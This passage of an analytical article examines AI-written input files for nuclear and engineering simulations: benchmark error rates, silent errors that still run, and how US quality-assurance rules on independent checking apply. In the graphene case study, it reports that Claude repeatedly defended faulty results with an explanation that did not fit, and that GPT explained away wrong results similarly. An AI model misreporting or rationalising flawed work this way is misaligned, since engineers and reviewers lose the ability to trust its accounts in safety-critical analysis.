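| The user manual | 60 | 110 | 28 |
| The manual and a catalogue of rules | 62 | 116 | 49 |
| The same, with running and repairing | Not tested | Not tested | 57 or 63, depending on the system |

Ji and Boriskina had a language model draw up the catalogue from the PHITS source code, and an expert then corrected and extended it. The catalogue helped far more than extra reasoning, which only raised the last column from 49 to 52. The first column may matter most for everyday work, because analysts often adapt an older file. In that column, the model succeeded 95% of the time without help.

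Repair can also introduce errors. One of the repairing systems failed 29 tasks. In four of them, a single attempt with the manual and catalogue had produced a correct file, but the repair process changed something that was already right. Most of the files from the 29 failed tasks still ran.

In the MELCOR project, Park and colleagues further trained small open models on pairs of descriptions and working input files. They used two simplified situations: water draining by gravity through a row of tanks, and heat transfer. The best model made structural errors in only 2 of 100 files. Another model's 100 files all ran, although 58 contained errors. These situations are much simpler than a complete reactor, and the team plans to move on to input files for real small reactors.

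Assistants may also reduce the user effect if the task is specified tightly enough. Sato and colleagues ran five PHITS tasks ten times each, with various assistants, language models and computers. One task was to find how much polyethylene must surround a californium neutron source to bring the dose rate at the surface down to 5 microsieverts per hour. In the three most tightly specified tasks, the runs gave essentially the same answer, apart from some exceptions that they examined separately. When the description is loose, the assistant makes choices that the analyst used to make. Another task asked for the proton energy that deposits the most energy in part of a snowman-shaped model. The prompt left the details of the shape open, and the answers ranged from 122 to 380 MeV.

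Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested newer models on a harder but less similar job. The models had to write Python programs for finite element analysis, which is used to calculate stresses and deformations. Each of the 15 models had five attempts at each of 17 tasks. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, was right in 87.1% of its attempts without being able to run its code.

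The same benchmark raises doubts about how consistently AI models perform from one attempt at a task to the next. When Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its programs, the estimated chance of at least one correct program in three attempts was 96.5%, but the chance that all three were correct was 77.1%.

Models can also miss errors in their own work. Hamdi and colleagues analysed 249 incorrect programs that models had submitted after a chance to test them. In 71 cases, the model's test calculations shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the program. Results improved when a second model tested the program without seeing its source code. With GPT-6 Astra writing and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, the chance of three correct programs in a row rose to 88.8%, and only six of the 85 submitted programs were wrong.

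### Half the effort, by the reviewers' own estimate

The best-known figure for time saved comes from a safety document, not an input file. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft tool drafted one chapter of a safety analysis for a facility at Idaho National Laboratory that will test small reactors. The chapter described the site, the plant and the outline of the safety case, assuming a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. Nuclear safety analysts found the chapter incomplete but acceptable as a first draft, and expected the tool to cut the effort of producing the document by about 50%.

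The reviewers arrived at the 50% figure by reading the draft and estimating how much time it would save compared with writing by hand. Nobody timed an analyst turning the draft into a finished chapter, or writing the same chapter from scratch. The team also had no earlier example in the new format to compare it with. Sinha Roy and colleagues later call the reduction "demonstrated", which is too strong for an informed guess by people who know the work. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, particularly if finding subtle errors in the draft takes longer than the reviewers assumed.

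The reviewers did find errors. The draft gave a thermal power of 600 MW, although the facility is limited to 20 MW. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other types of reactor. It also contained leftover conversation between the AI agents that had written it. A specialist can spot most of these errors without opening a source document.

The project team found a different error when it compared the tool's version of one section with versions by other AI models. The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the tool had written 10,500, which looks plausible to anyone who doesn't check the source. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave the correct limit from the same prompt. The tool used GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, so the case study probably understates what current assistants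 can do.

The study by Sinha Roy and colleagues comes closest to measuring human review, because qualified people read AI-written text and commented on it. But it didn't establish how many errors the chapter contained, so the share the reviewers found is unknown. The studies of MOOSE, PHITS, MELCOR and finite element programs mainly scored the tools' output by running it or comparing it with a reference. Sato and colleagues list human verification among their practical lessons, and Abulawi and colleagues call manual review essential, but neither group measured how well people do it.

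Abulawi and colleagues also leave the comparison with human analysts to future work. An assistant that succeeds in 95% of editing tasks is better than analysts who succeed in 85%, but worse than analysts who succeed in 99%. Without that comparison, even a very good benchmark score can't show that an assistant writes fewer than a third as many errors as the person it replaces.

With little extra work, AutoSAM's tests could have helped show whether analysts catch the system's errors. The system missed six of the 51 items it needed from the PDFs, and the analyst is supposed to notice such gaps in the review file. Giving that file and the PDFs to a few analysts who didn't know what was missing would have shown how many of the six they found.

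## The view that the checking procedure matters more than the author

The nuclear industry's quality-assurance tradition offers an approach that doesn't need the missing comparison between assistants and analysts. Novices, experts and language models all make mistakes, and nobody knows beforehand which entries are wrong, so safety has to depend on checking the input file. Someone other than the file's author should check it and record the check, using a method suited to the errors that author is likely to make.

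If a file contains ten errors, raising the detection rate from the illustrative 67% to 90% would cut the number left after checking from 3.3 to one, whoever wrote the file. To get the same result at 67%, the author would have to make only three errors instead of ten. A company also controls its own checking procedure, but the supplier of an AI assistant may replace the underlying model at any time.

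The history of the user effect gives some support to this view. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, people expected a new generation of codes to reduce the user effect drastically, but many standard problems showed that they had not, so checks were still needed. The parallel is imperfect because analysts still wrote the input files for those codes, whereas an AI assistant writes the file for them.

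This view's weak point is its assumption that a check works equally well whoever wrote the file. In the flight and prescribing experiments, people missed more problems when a machine they relied on failed. A procedure that finds 90% of the errors in a colleague's file may therefore find a smaller share of those in an assistant's.

### What the US rules require

Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets quality-assurance rules for US nuclear power plants, and its Criterion III covers design control. *Design Control*, a guide for inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Lara, Tifft and colleagues, reprints the criterion in full. The criterion applies to reactor physics, stress, thermal-hydraulic and accident analysis, among other work. It requires companies to verify that a design is adequate and gives three examples of how to do so, which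 the ball of water can illustrate.

- *Design review.* A second engineer compares the file with the drawing and the MCNP manual, and should notice that the density of 1.0 lacks its minus sign.
- *An alternate or simplified calculation.* The engineer works out the mass of the ball by hand and finds that the model's ball is ten times too heavy.
- *Testing.* Someone measures the neutrons coming out of a real ball of water. If a company relies on a test alone, it must test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions, which is seldom possible for a reactor accident.

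The check must come from "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", though they may work for the same organisation. Design changes need controls as strict as those for the original design. If an assistant changes the time step in an approved file, someone must check the file again.

Criterion III specifies who must check a design, but not how many errors the check must find, so a careful reviewer and a hurried one can both formally satisfy it. A similar US Department of Energy rule for its own nuclear facilities, reproduced on the legal website ChanRobles, requires people other than those who did the work to verify a design before anyone approves or implements it.

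The design control part of NQA-1, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, has long required an analysis to contain enough information for a qualified person to check it without going back to the originator. For an AI-written file, this means recording the sources and assumptions, because an assistant that is asked later why it chose a value may give a plausible reason that played no part in the choice. NQA-1 also allows the originator's supervisor to do the check, provided it is more than cursory, but normally not if the supervisor set the design inputs or dictated a single approach.

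A company can have the programme that rules of this kind require and still miss important errors. The NRC's *Quality Assurance Requirements for the Design of Nuclear Power Plants* (1976) described an acceptable way to meet Appendix B in design work. Lara and colleagues recount that NRC inspections in the early to mid-1990s nevertheless found broad weaknesses in how some plants controlled their designs. Safety reports did not match the plants as built or modified, and some of the deficiencies affected whether required equipment could do its job. The inspections can't show how many more errors there would have been without Appendix B.

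### What the Nuclear Energy Agency recommends

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's report on reducing the user effect ends with fifteen recommendations. Six concern organisation and responsibilities, five competence, and four checks and assessments. Several are general management advice, such as planning adequately and communicating well. The table lists the ones most relevant to input files and applies them to an AI assistant.

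| What the agency recommends | What it would mean for an AI-written file |
|---|---|
| Give review and approval to people with the authority, competence and time to do them well | Some of the hours saved in writing go into checking |
| Document issues in as much detail as their importance deserves | Keep the prompts, source pages and assumed values, above all for entries that affect safety |
| Give users manuals, guidelines and full documentation of the code | The reviewer knows the code's conventions and doesn't rely on the assistant for them |
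| Run sensitivity and uncertainty studies | Vary the assistant's time step and nodalization and see whether the answer changes |
| Monitor the quality of the work and look for common features in the failures | Log the errors found in every file, so that a wrong convention shows up as a pattern |
| Have the code report overall mass and energy balances | Look for water or heat that appears or vanishes during the run |

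None of the fifteen explicitly calls for an independent check of the input file. Elsewhere in the agency's report, the survey of current practice describes an independent analyst or senior expert verifying the work and a group leader approving it, and the conclusion strongly recommends that an expert supervisor or team leader independently check the results. NQA-1 would not normally allow a team leader who had chosen the inputs to do this check.

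The agency based its recommendations on earlier reports and a questionnaire answered by eleven organisations in eight countries. The recommendations therefore reflect what experienced organisations considered good practice. No experiment compared companies that followed them with companies that did not, so it is unknown how much they raise the detection rate.

Two of the agency's warnings have become more relevant. In 1998 an analyst could use the manuals to build an unqualified model of a whole plant in a few weeks, which the agency discouraged. An AI assistant could make this much quicker. The second warning concerned the pre-processor, a program that helps analysts build an input file and checks it for inconsistencies. The organisations favoured using one, but the agency noted that "one cannot depend on it".

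### Is the engineer the author or the checker?

In Criterion III, "those who performed the original design" refers back to individuals and groups, so the author of an input file has to be a person or a team. If an assistant drafts the file, the obvious candidate is the engineer who instructed it. A company that wanted to save labour could argue instead that the assistant performed the original design, so that the engineer's review alone satisfies the criterion, but the wording is evidence against that reading.

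The purpose of the rule leads to the same answer for most files. An independent checker is useful because authors can't see their own misunderstandings. An engineer who types the wrong relief-valve pressure into a prompt will see nothing wrong with it in the finished file. If the assistant leaves out a minus sign by mistake, the same engineer reads that line with fresh eyes. The engineer is therefore an independent checker of what the assistant added, but not of the instructions, the choice of sources or any values the engineer corrected. An analyst who approves AutoSAM's review file is as responsible for its values as if they had typed them.

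Under NQA-1, a supervisor who sets the inputs and leaves a junior analyst to write the file should not normally verify it. An engineer who prompts an AI assistant to write the file is doing much the same thing.

Counting an engineer's review of an AI-written draft as the independent check can leave more errors in the file. Suppose a draft contains 12 errors and each person who checks it finds half of those still there. An analyst who writes the file and rereads it leaves six, and a colleague's check then leaves three. If an assistant writes the draft and one engineer reviews it, six remain. This shorter procedure would leave three only if the assistant's draft had just six errors. The example overstates the benefit of the two-person procedure, because a colleague may well miss the same errors that the analyst missed. But losing the analyst's check of their own work still matters, because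 Hanson's interviews showed that engineers do find some of their own errors.

A second person is therefore still needed when a file supports a safety claim and the reviewing engineer helped to produce it. If one engineer writes the prompt and another, who had no part in it, checks the file against the source documents, the company already has its author and its checker. The assistant saves the labour of writing the file, but two people are still involved in either case, as before.

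Sinha Roy and colleagues planned this kind of separation for their test of an AI-written safety analysis. The people who had written the official version could advise on which sources the tool should use, but the experts who scored the AI's version against it had to be "completely independent" of those writers and would use an agreed checklist. Finally, Department of Energy staff would carry out a mock regulatory review. The case study would count as a success if the document met the department's acceptance criteria, though reviewers can accept a document that contains errors.

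Two people checking the same file can still fail to judge it independently. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) recommends that reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's output. For an input file, the second engineer could work out the most important values from the drawings before opening it. If the file arrives marked as approved by a colleague, the second engineer has less reason to look for errors.

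### Could a second machine do the check?

Some developers want AI to do part of the independent review as well. In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear describe a system from Idaho National Laboratory that drafts safety reports for reactors. They tried it on 53 sections of the report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University, using about 140 documents. The system breaks the documents into passages and tells the language model to cite one for every factual claim. It then scores each sentence by how close its meaning is to the retrieved passages and flags any that score below 0.30.

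An optional last step passes the flagged sentences to a second instance of a language model, set up as an "independent judge". Mandelli and colleagues suggest that a company could submit the judge's log with the safety report to demonstrate independent review.

The log would be weak evidence of that, because the judge reads only the sentences the system has flagged. The sentence in which Microsoft's tool misstated the leakage limit, for instance, would be almost identical to a correct one, so it would probably score well above 0.30 and never reach the judge. The system also flags any quantity whose value differs between sections of the draft. This check would catch the wrong limit if the right one appeared elsewhere, but not if the limit appeared only once or was wrong every time.

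A similar view appears in slides in the NRC's document library about another task, evaluating changes to a plant under section 50.59 of the regulations. The slides list self-checking, peer checking and independent verification as human tools that also work for AI. A second model can help, as it did in the tests by Hamdi and colleagues. But it is not an individual or group in the sense of Criterion III, and two copies of the same model may make the same mistake about a code's conventions.

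A company can't establish that a particular file is right by testing the assistant thoroughly once beforehand, because the file also depends on the prompt and the source documents. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for testing language models at four stages, from the training data to monitoring in use, with automated tests and human experts at every stage. Such testing can show which errors an assistant tends to make, and so help reviewers choose a suitable check.

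### What regulators have said

The NRC has mostly written about its own use of AI. The AI policy in its compliance plan (NRC, 2025) covers systems that the agency develops, buys or uses, and expressly excludes regulatory action on other parties' AI. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* also deals with how the agency should adopt AI. The NRC's web page *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the term the US government now uses for AI, reports a public workshop on 15 September 2026. The workshop covered the agency's own uses of AI and the regulatory and technical questions that AI raises across the nuclear industry. The page sets no rule for analyses drafted by an AI assistant, and does not address whether the engineer reviewing them is the author or the checker.

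In its 2025 work on AI, the International Atomic Energy Agency stresses explainability and a graded, risk-informed approach to deployment, according to Stein's summary. Under a graded approach, engineers would check input files more strictly where an error could do more harm.

The US Department of Energy is promoting AI-written licensing documents and wants a formal working group with the NRC on them, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*. One of the department's near-term priorities is a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies. In the longer term, it envisions AI writing the documents that show compliance with NQA-1. An assistant could then produce both a safety analysis and its quality records, and a complete set of records would be much weaker evidence that a person had checked anything.

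The general quality-assurance rules may also change. On 1 July 2026 the NRC announced a proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that includes a voluntary alternative to Appendix B called Appendix T. Applicants who meet certain conditions could match the strictness of quality assurance to each component's importance for safety. The NRC would also stop overseeing some suppliers of products and services. If those include firms that supply safety calculations, a 1998 warning from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency applies: experience shows that one should not assume such a firm has a quality-assurance system.

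Another part of the proposal would let plant owners change some calculation methods without asking the NRC first, if they have an acceptable programme for verifying and validating their models and quantifying the uncertainty. More would then depend on the owners' own checks. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The quality-assurance changes were not yet final in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order.

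### A ban, or the rules that already exist?

The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that better checking is not enough. The institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, wants the US government to ban generative AI wherever safety is at stake in nuclear permitting. It argues that language models often give inaccurate answers, invent facts and overgeneralise scientific conclusions, and that even tiny errors can compromise safety thresholds and lead to catastrophe. It also points out that licensing requires operators to take responsibility for their plants' risks.

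The institute's evidence on accuracy is dated and indirect. Its sources, from 2024 and 2025, cover tasks such as answering short factual questions and summarizing research papers. The MOOSE tests showed that an assistant that has a code's manual and can run its own files is in a different position. Tiny errors are just as dangerous when an analyst makes them. A ban would improve safety only if files written by people contained fewer errors after checking, and nobody has shown that they do.

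The case for a ban is stronger when it rests on reviewers' limited capacity to check. Sinha Roy and colleagues note that the NRC's review of NuScale's reactor design took over 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages. AI greatly reduces the work of producing pages. If it doesn't reduce the work of verifying them as much, reviewers will either fall behind or check less of each document. The NRC could use AI to keep up, and says the technology is already strengthening its review of complex applications. But if the applicant and the regulator rely on similar models, both may overlook the same error. A limit on how much AI-written material an applicant may submit without evidence of human checking would address this more directly than a ban.

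The opposite objection is that existing rules already cover AI. Criterion III applies to an accident analysis whether the analyst used a spreadsheet or a language model, and the plant's owner remains responsible for the analysis. The slides on plant changes come close to this position by applying familiar human checks to AI. The objection is a good argument against exempting AI-written files from review and against writing separate rules for every new tool. It is a weaker argument that nothing needs to change, because a company can still treat one engineer as both the person who produced the file and the person who independently checked it.

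Stein takes a middle position. Existing NRC guidance covers how to divide tasks between people and machines and how to design the displays they use. Stein considers it a foundation to be extended to slow technical reviews, long-term changes in reviewers' behaviour, and accountability within teams. A review that lasts months is helped by having several layers, written reasoning and no need for snap judgements. But over those months people can get used to reliable output, and in a large team everyone can assume that somebody else has checked.

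Besides an independent first view, Stein proposes four other controls: stating the AI's uncertainty and limits at the outset, making its output traceable to evidence, holding regular reviews with the AI switched off, and monitoring with clear accountability. These are reasonable responses to known problems, but Stein reports no trial of them in nuclear work. Medical evidence that Stein cites also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on explanations. When an AI tool gave clinicians biased advice, their diagnostic accuracy was 9.1 points lower than without the tool, even when explanations were added. A reviewer who sees a source reference beside every entry may likewise feel reassured without opening the source.

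The NRC could clarify who counts as an author of an AI-written file without creating a new set of AI rules. It could state that anyone who writes the prompt, chooses the sources or edits the file is one of its authors under Criterion III. Companies would then still need a second engineer to check the file, but the criterion would not specify how thorough the check must be.

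## Do errors in AI-written input files show when the simulation runs?

How thoroughly engineers need to check an input file depends partly on which errors the simulation code catches. If an error stops the run, the assistant can repair the file, and a light review may be enough. If the run finishes with a plausible but wrong result, someone has to find the error another way. People who build AI assistants rely on errors stopping the run, while those who worry about complacency are thinking of errors that don't. For those who put the checking procedure first, knowing which errors the code misses determines what the procedure should look for.

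Tests published in 2026 show that running a file exposes many errors but misses many others. In the most detailed test, 41% to 60% of the files that ran described a different problem from the one requested. The models in that test had little help, and the best current assistants probably do better.

### What a code can notice

A simulation code stops when it can't read the input file or solve the resulting equations, but it can't check whether the file describes what the analyst wanted. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) gives an example from electronics. Two equal resistors in series across a 5 V supply should give 2.50 V at the point between them. If the far end of the second resistor is connected to an unused point instead of to ground, no current flows and the voltage is 5.00 V. The circuit simulator ngspice reports no error in either case, because a real circuit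 can have a resistor with one end unconnected.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) effectively tests this for MOOSE. Song and colleagues took input files written by experts and put one deliberate error, called a seeded error, into each, such as a doubled coefficient, a deleted term or a reversed sign. They then ran 96 of the altered files. Three had no reference solution to compare with. Of the other 93, one failed to run and two exceeded the time limit, so running the files exposed at most 3 of the 93 errors. Yet in 75 of the 80 cases where a point-by-point comparison was possible, the altered file gave a different result from the original.

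Simply running the file detected about 3% of the seeded physics errors. The rate for misspelt commands would be far higher, but Song and colleagues didn't seed any.

### How often files that run describe the wrong problem

AI models make both kinds of error, so it matters how common each is. Song and colleagues built MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests in ordinary technical language. The requests cover heat conduction, flow through porous media, the deformation of solids and other subjects, and each has a reference file written by an expert. A program compared the equations, coefficients, boundary conditions and starting conditions in every AI-written file with those in its reference.

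In the first three rows of the results table, the models received only the request. In the other five, they first wrote their own specification of the problem, and a program corrected wrong parameter names and similar small errors before the run.

| Model | Ran and agreed on every check | Ran but could not be fully compared | Ran but differed from the reference (share of files that ran) | All files that ran (of 220) |
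|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 27 | 59 (41%) | 145 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 13 | 66 (59%) | 112 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 6 | 55 (60%) | 91 |
| GPT-5.4, with specification | 39 | 18 | 75 (57%) | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with specification | 17 | 9 | 52 (67%) | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna, with specification | 29 | 8 | 73 (66%) | 110 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with specification | 37 | 9 | 97 (68%) | 143 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, with specification | 75 | 18 | 40 (30%) | 133 |

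A file counted as having run if MOOSE finished, started solving before it reported an error, or reported no error within two seconds. This definition is broad, but a stricter one changes the results little. Of the 348 files in the first three rows that counted as having run, 272 ran to completion, and 39% to 56% of those differed from the reference, depending on the model.

The first three models wrote 660 files. Of these, 312 didn't run, 180 ran but differed from the reference, and 122 ran and matched it on every check. Running the files therefore exposed many faulty ones, as the builders of assistants would expect. But a file that fails to run may also contain silent errors, and fixing the error that stopped the run leaves those in place.

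Newer models did not reliably do better. Under the same conditions, GPT-6 Sol wrote 11 more files that ran than GPT-5.4 did, but two fewer that agreed with the reference throughout. Judging the two models by whether their files ran would therefore have meant picking the wrong one. GPT-6.1 Terra wrote about twice as many fully correct files as either, so the high error rates are not inherent to language models.

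### What was wrong in those files

Of the 180 files in the first three rows that ran but differed from the reference:

- 104 had a wrong coefficient, such as a conductivity;
- 83 had a wrong boundary condition, which sets what happens at the edges of the model;
- 30 had a missing, extra or wrong term in the equations;
- 24 had a wrong starting condition;
- 14 had wrong material behaviour;
- 2 had a wrong link between variables, or treated a changing problem as steady or the reverse.

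Some files had several of these errors. Another seven were wrong only in the size of the region or the length of time simulated.

The number of wrong coefficients is surprising, because the instructions told the models to copy every stated value exactly and never to replace one with 1.0. This is evidence against the claim that an assistant copies the four-hundredth value as accurately as the first. But some of these errors may not be copying errors. In one of GPT-5.4's later files, heat diffused with a coefficient of 1, although the model's own specification said 30. MOOSE has a standard diffusion term that takes no coefficient and is equivalent to using 1. A model that picks this term makes the error without typing a wrong number, so a reviewer who checks the numbers in the file against the data sheet won't find it.

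The mix of errors also depends on the model. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 59 wrong files, 33 had a wrong boundary condition and 18 had a wrong coefficient. Of GPT-5.4's 66 wrong files, 28 had a wrong boundary condition and 46 had a wrong coefficient. A reviewer who has learned one assistant's usual errors may therefore look in the wrong places when the company switches to another.

### Did the errors change the answer?

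An input file can differ from a reference and still give the same result, so Song and colleagues solved a subset of 98 problems and compared the solutions. Among the AI-written files that finished and allowed a fair comparison, 63 differed from the reference and 48 agreed with it on every check. The solution was off by more than 1% for 56 of the 63 files that differed and 6 of the 48 that agreed.

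Most of the errors were far larger than 1%. Song and colleagues measured the difference between the two solutions as a fraction of the size of the correct one, so a solution that was wrongly zero everywhere would score 1. The median for the 63 differing files was 1.93. An engineer with a rough idea of the right answer could have caught many of these errors.

One of the differing files set a diffusivity through a parameter that MOOSE ignores. The result was still correct because the solution to that problem was the same everywhere, which left nothing to diffuse. Comparing results could not have exposed this error, but it would matter if someone adapted the file for a problem where the solution varies. Among the files that passed every check, two were off by about 100% because the mesh, the grid on which MOOSE solves the equations, was too coarse to capture a thin reacting layer. The mesh in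 the expert's file was also too coarse, so its answer could not be trusted either.

### How far the MooseBench rates apply

These rates do not describe the best AI agents of late 2026. The OpenAI models ran with reasoning switched off, and the main counts come from a single attempt at each request, in which the model could not consult a manual or run the file and revise it. Li and colleagues' MOOSEnger lets a model do both, and GPT 5.2 wrote far more runnable files with it than without it. But nobody has compared those files with expert references, so the number that contain silent errors is unknown.

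The comparison also counts an equivalent formulation or a different system of units as a difference, and one of the 63 differing files was a false alarm of this kind. An error in an expert reference file would count against the AI model. Song and colleagues had already found such errors, and one revision corrected 38 reaction terms in 34 of the 220 expert files.

Experts' files can contain silent errors too. About 15% of them needed a correction to at least one term, even though the experts were writing a benchmark and knew that others would use it. This figure can't be compared directly with the 41% to 60%, because the experts' files had been through checks that the models' files had not.

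### A newcomer models graphene growth

MooseBench counts errors in finished files. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how such errors persist while someone is building a model. A researcher with a background in electrical engineering and no experience of MOOSE or fluid mechanics used AI assistants to simulate a tube furnace in which methane gas deposits graphene, a single layer of carbon, on copper foil. The assistants were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and later GPT-5.5, used in Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, used in Claude Code.

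When the researcher asked for the whole model in one prompt, the simulation failed to converge every time, which was an obvious failure. When the researcher built the model in six stages, the simulations ran, but two less obvious kinds of failure appeared. Chiang and He call these "false summits", where a simulation converges and looks plausible but has the wrong physics, and "silent drift", where an unchecked value or assumption passes from one stage to the next.

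#### A missing density

Without guidance from the research literature, both assistants got the equation for the methane wrong. The correct equation is

$$\frac{\partial(\rho Y)}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot(\rho\,\mathbf{u}\,Y) = \nabla\cdot(\rho D\,\nabla Y)$$

where ρ is the density of the gas, **u** its velocity, Y the fraction of its mass that is methane, and D a measure of how readily methane diffuses. The equation keeps account of the methane in each small volume of the furnace:

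- The first term, ∂(ρY)/∂t, is the rate at which the mass of methane in the volume changes.
- The second, ∇·(ρ**u**Y), is the methane that the moving gas carries out of the volume, minus what it carries in.
- The third, ∇·(ρD∇Y), is the methane that diffuses into the volume, minus what diffuses out.

In the second term, the assistants wrote ∇·(**u**Y), leaving out the density. This would be harmless if the density were constant, but the gas heats from 300 K to 1,273 K in the furnace, which makes it about a quarter as dense and about four times as fast. With the density included, these two changes cancel, and as much methane flows out of the heated section as flows in. Without it, the equation has about four times as much methane leaving as entering, so the code lowers the methane level to make the two equal.

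As a result, methane disappears in the hot part of the furnace, just where the copper foil should be using it up. In one version, the methane fell by less than 1%, in a small patch around the foil. In another, which effectively removed the faulty term, it fell to about 27% of its inlet value over much of the furnace. Both drops look like the effect of a chemical reaction, so an ordinary run does not reveal the error. A run with the reaction switched off would have revealed it, because the methane level should then hardly change.

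#### A velocity four times too high

The clearest case of silent drift was the gas speed at the inlet, which GPT set to 14.6 m/s instead of the correct 3.45 m/s. The test at that stage compared the speed in the middle of the tube with the speed at the inlet. Both were about four times too high, so their ratio was unchanged and the model passed. The error remained through 13 further prompts.

The wrong value is almost exactly what the inlet calculation gives if it uses the furnace temperature of 1,273 K instead of the inlet temperature of 300 K. Chiang and He don't say where the value came from, but this mix-up would explain why the error was so hard to notice, since the value is a reasonable speed for gas inside this furnace but not at the inlet.

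An omission can stay hidden in the same way. GPT left the copper foil out of the model, which made no visible difference until a later stage, when the flow should have split around the foil but didn't.

#### Asking the assistant about a strange result

The most worrying failure came when the researcher questioned the results. Claude's model of how graphene covers the copper went through three faulty revisions.

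1. The first left out a factor of (1 − θ), where θ is the share of the copper already covered. Without it, carbon keeps being added at the full rate even when no bare copper is left. It also left out the hydrogen that removes some of the carbon.
2. The second used a fixed methane level instead of the local one, mixed up units, and applied the reaction at a boundary where it had no effect.
3. The third had a density formula upside down. Graphene covered 98.5% of the copper in half a second, roughly 200 times faster than it should have.

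Claude defended the results of all three by citing a low Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which gas flow and diffusion supply its reactants. When the researcher questioned the 98.5%, Claude gave the same explanation. It gave a more detailed version after a second prompt, and after a third it framed the explanation differently but reached the same conclusion. The researcher found the errors only by going through the equations by hand.

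The explanation didn't fit all the results. A low Damköhler number means that the reaction is slow compared with the supply of gas, which can explain why the methane level barely changed but not why the copper was covered 200 times too fast. Somebody who knew the subject might have noticed this, but the researcher didn't have that background, and the usual numerical checks showed no problem. The simulation converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 100%, and the mass balanced almost perfectly.

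GPT also explained away wrong results in a similar way. But the study followed only one researcher on one problem, and that researcher also classified the failures. It shows that these failures can happen and how they escape notice, but not how often they happen to experienced analysts. An expert in reactor physics who uses an assistant for an unfamiliar kind of flow problem may be in much the same position as the newcomer.

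### Better models leave fewer errors, but quieter ones

A much larger test comes from mechanical engineering. Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, asked 34 models to write simulations of mechanical systems such as pendulums, slider-cranks and simple vehicles. Each model attempted 50 kinds of task, each 20 times with different numbers. The table groups the results by whether the simulation ran. The last column is calculated from the others.

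| Models | Did not run to the end | Ran but failed a check | Correct | Share of failures that still ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 open-weight models (average) | 31.7% | 31.2% | 37.1% | 50% |
| Best eight open-weight models (average) | 9.9% | 17.1% | 73.0% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 12.9% | 86.0% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 91.4% | 97% |

Better models make fewer errors of both kinds, but the errors that stop the run disappear first. With Claude Opus 4.8, almost every faulty simulation still ran. Reviewers will then catch a smaller share of the errors even if they are just as careful, as in the earlier example of an assistant that avoids only the obvious errors.

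The third column somewhat overstates the number of wrong answers, because a simulation could fail a check on its parameters or components and still compute the right motion. Counting only cases with the wrong motion gives about 12.6% for the best eight open-weight models and 3.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Many of the errors were small geometric mistakes. In one of the harder tasks, not among the 50, models had to place a flexible table on the ground. The reference point was at the centre of the tabletop, so the table had to be raised by the height of its legs plus half the thickness of the top. Many models left out the half thickness, which put the feet slightly below ground.

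Gerstmayr and colleagues also checked by hand the tasks that the best models had failed, and found that some of the failures were due to mistakes in the task descriptions or in the experts' own simulations. They report that the best model uncovered roughly as many human errors as it made itself on these tasks. They don't give the numbers, and the experts' errors were found over several rounds of work on the benchmark, so this isn't a fair comparison of the model and the experts. But the result supports the idea that an assistant could be useful for checking human work, and it is consistent with the corrections to the MooseBench references.

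### Harder tasks and tighter tests

The share of silent errors also depends on the difficulty of the task. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, tested eight models on input scripts for LAMMPS, a code that simulates the motion of atoms. They counted a script as having run if it got through ten time steps, in some cases only after they had replaced the formula for the forces between atoms with a dummy. The easiest task was to bring a block of aluminium to room temperature and pressure. Of 80 scripts, 67 ran and 58 were correct. The hardest was to fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target at 2 km/s. Only 13 of 80 scripts ran, and one was correct.

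Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the eight models, wrote 30 scripts. Of these, 24 ran, and an automatic scoring program judged 20 of those correct. The other four that ran were all for the projectile.

Units caused some of the worst errors. The task called for a system of units in which LAMMPS measures speed in ångströms per picosecond, so 2 km/s should be entered as 20. Models often entered 2000, the figure in metres per second, which makes the projectile a hundred times too fast. As with the missing minus sign in the ball of water, the number is valid but means the wrong thing. Models also sometimes gave the spacing between atoms in a crystal as 1 ångström, apparently as a placeholder.

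Holbrook and colleagues then gave two Claude models an automatic checker to use while writing, and five of the six resulting scripts were correct. The sixth passed every automatic stage, but its box of atoms was 3.3 times too large in each direction because the model had multiplied by the crystal spacing one time too many. A person could have seen the problem in a picture of the simulated system.

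In one study, most of the failures were visible. Bamber and Wong (2026), in *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model*, had a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B, simulate an electron beam hitting a 2 mm sheet of silicon. They used TOPAS, a particle code that also has clinical uses. In 50 runs:

- 21 passed a statistical comparison with a reference simulation;
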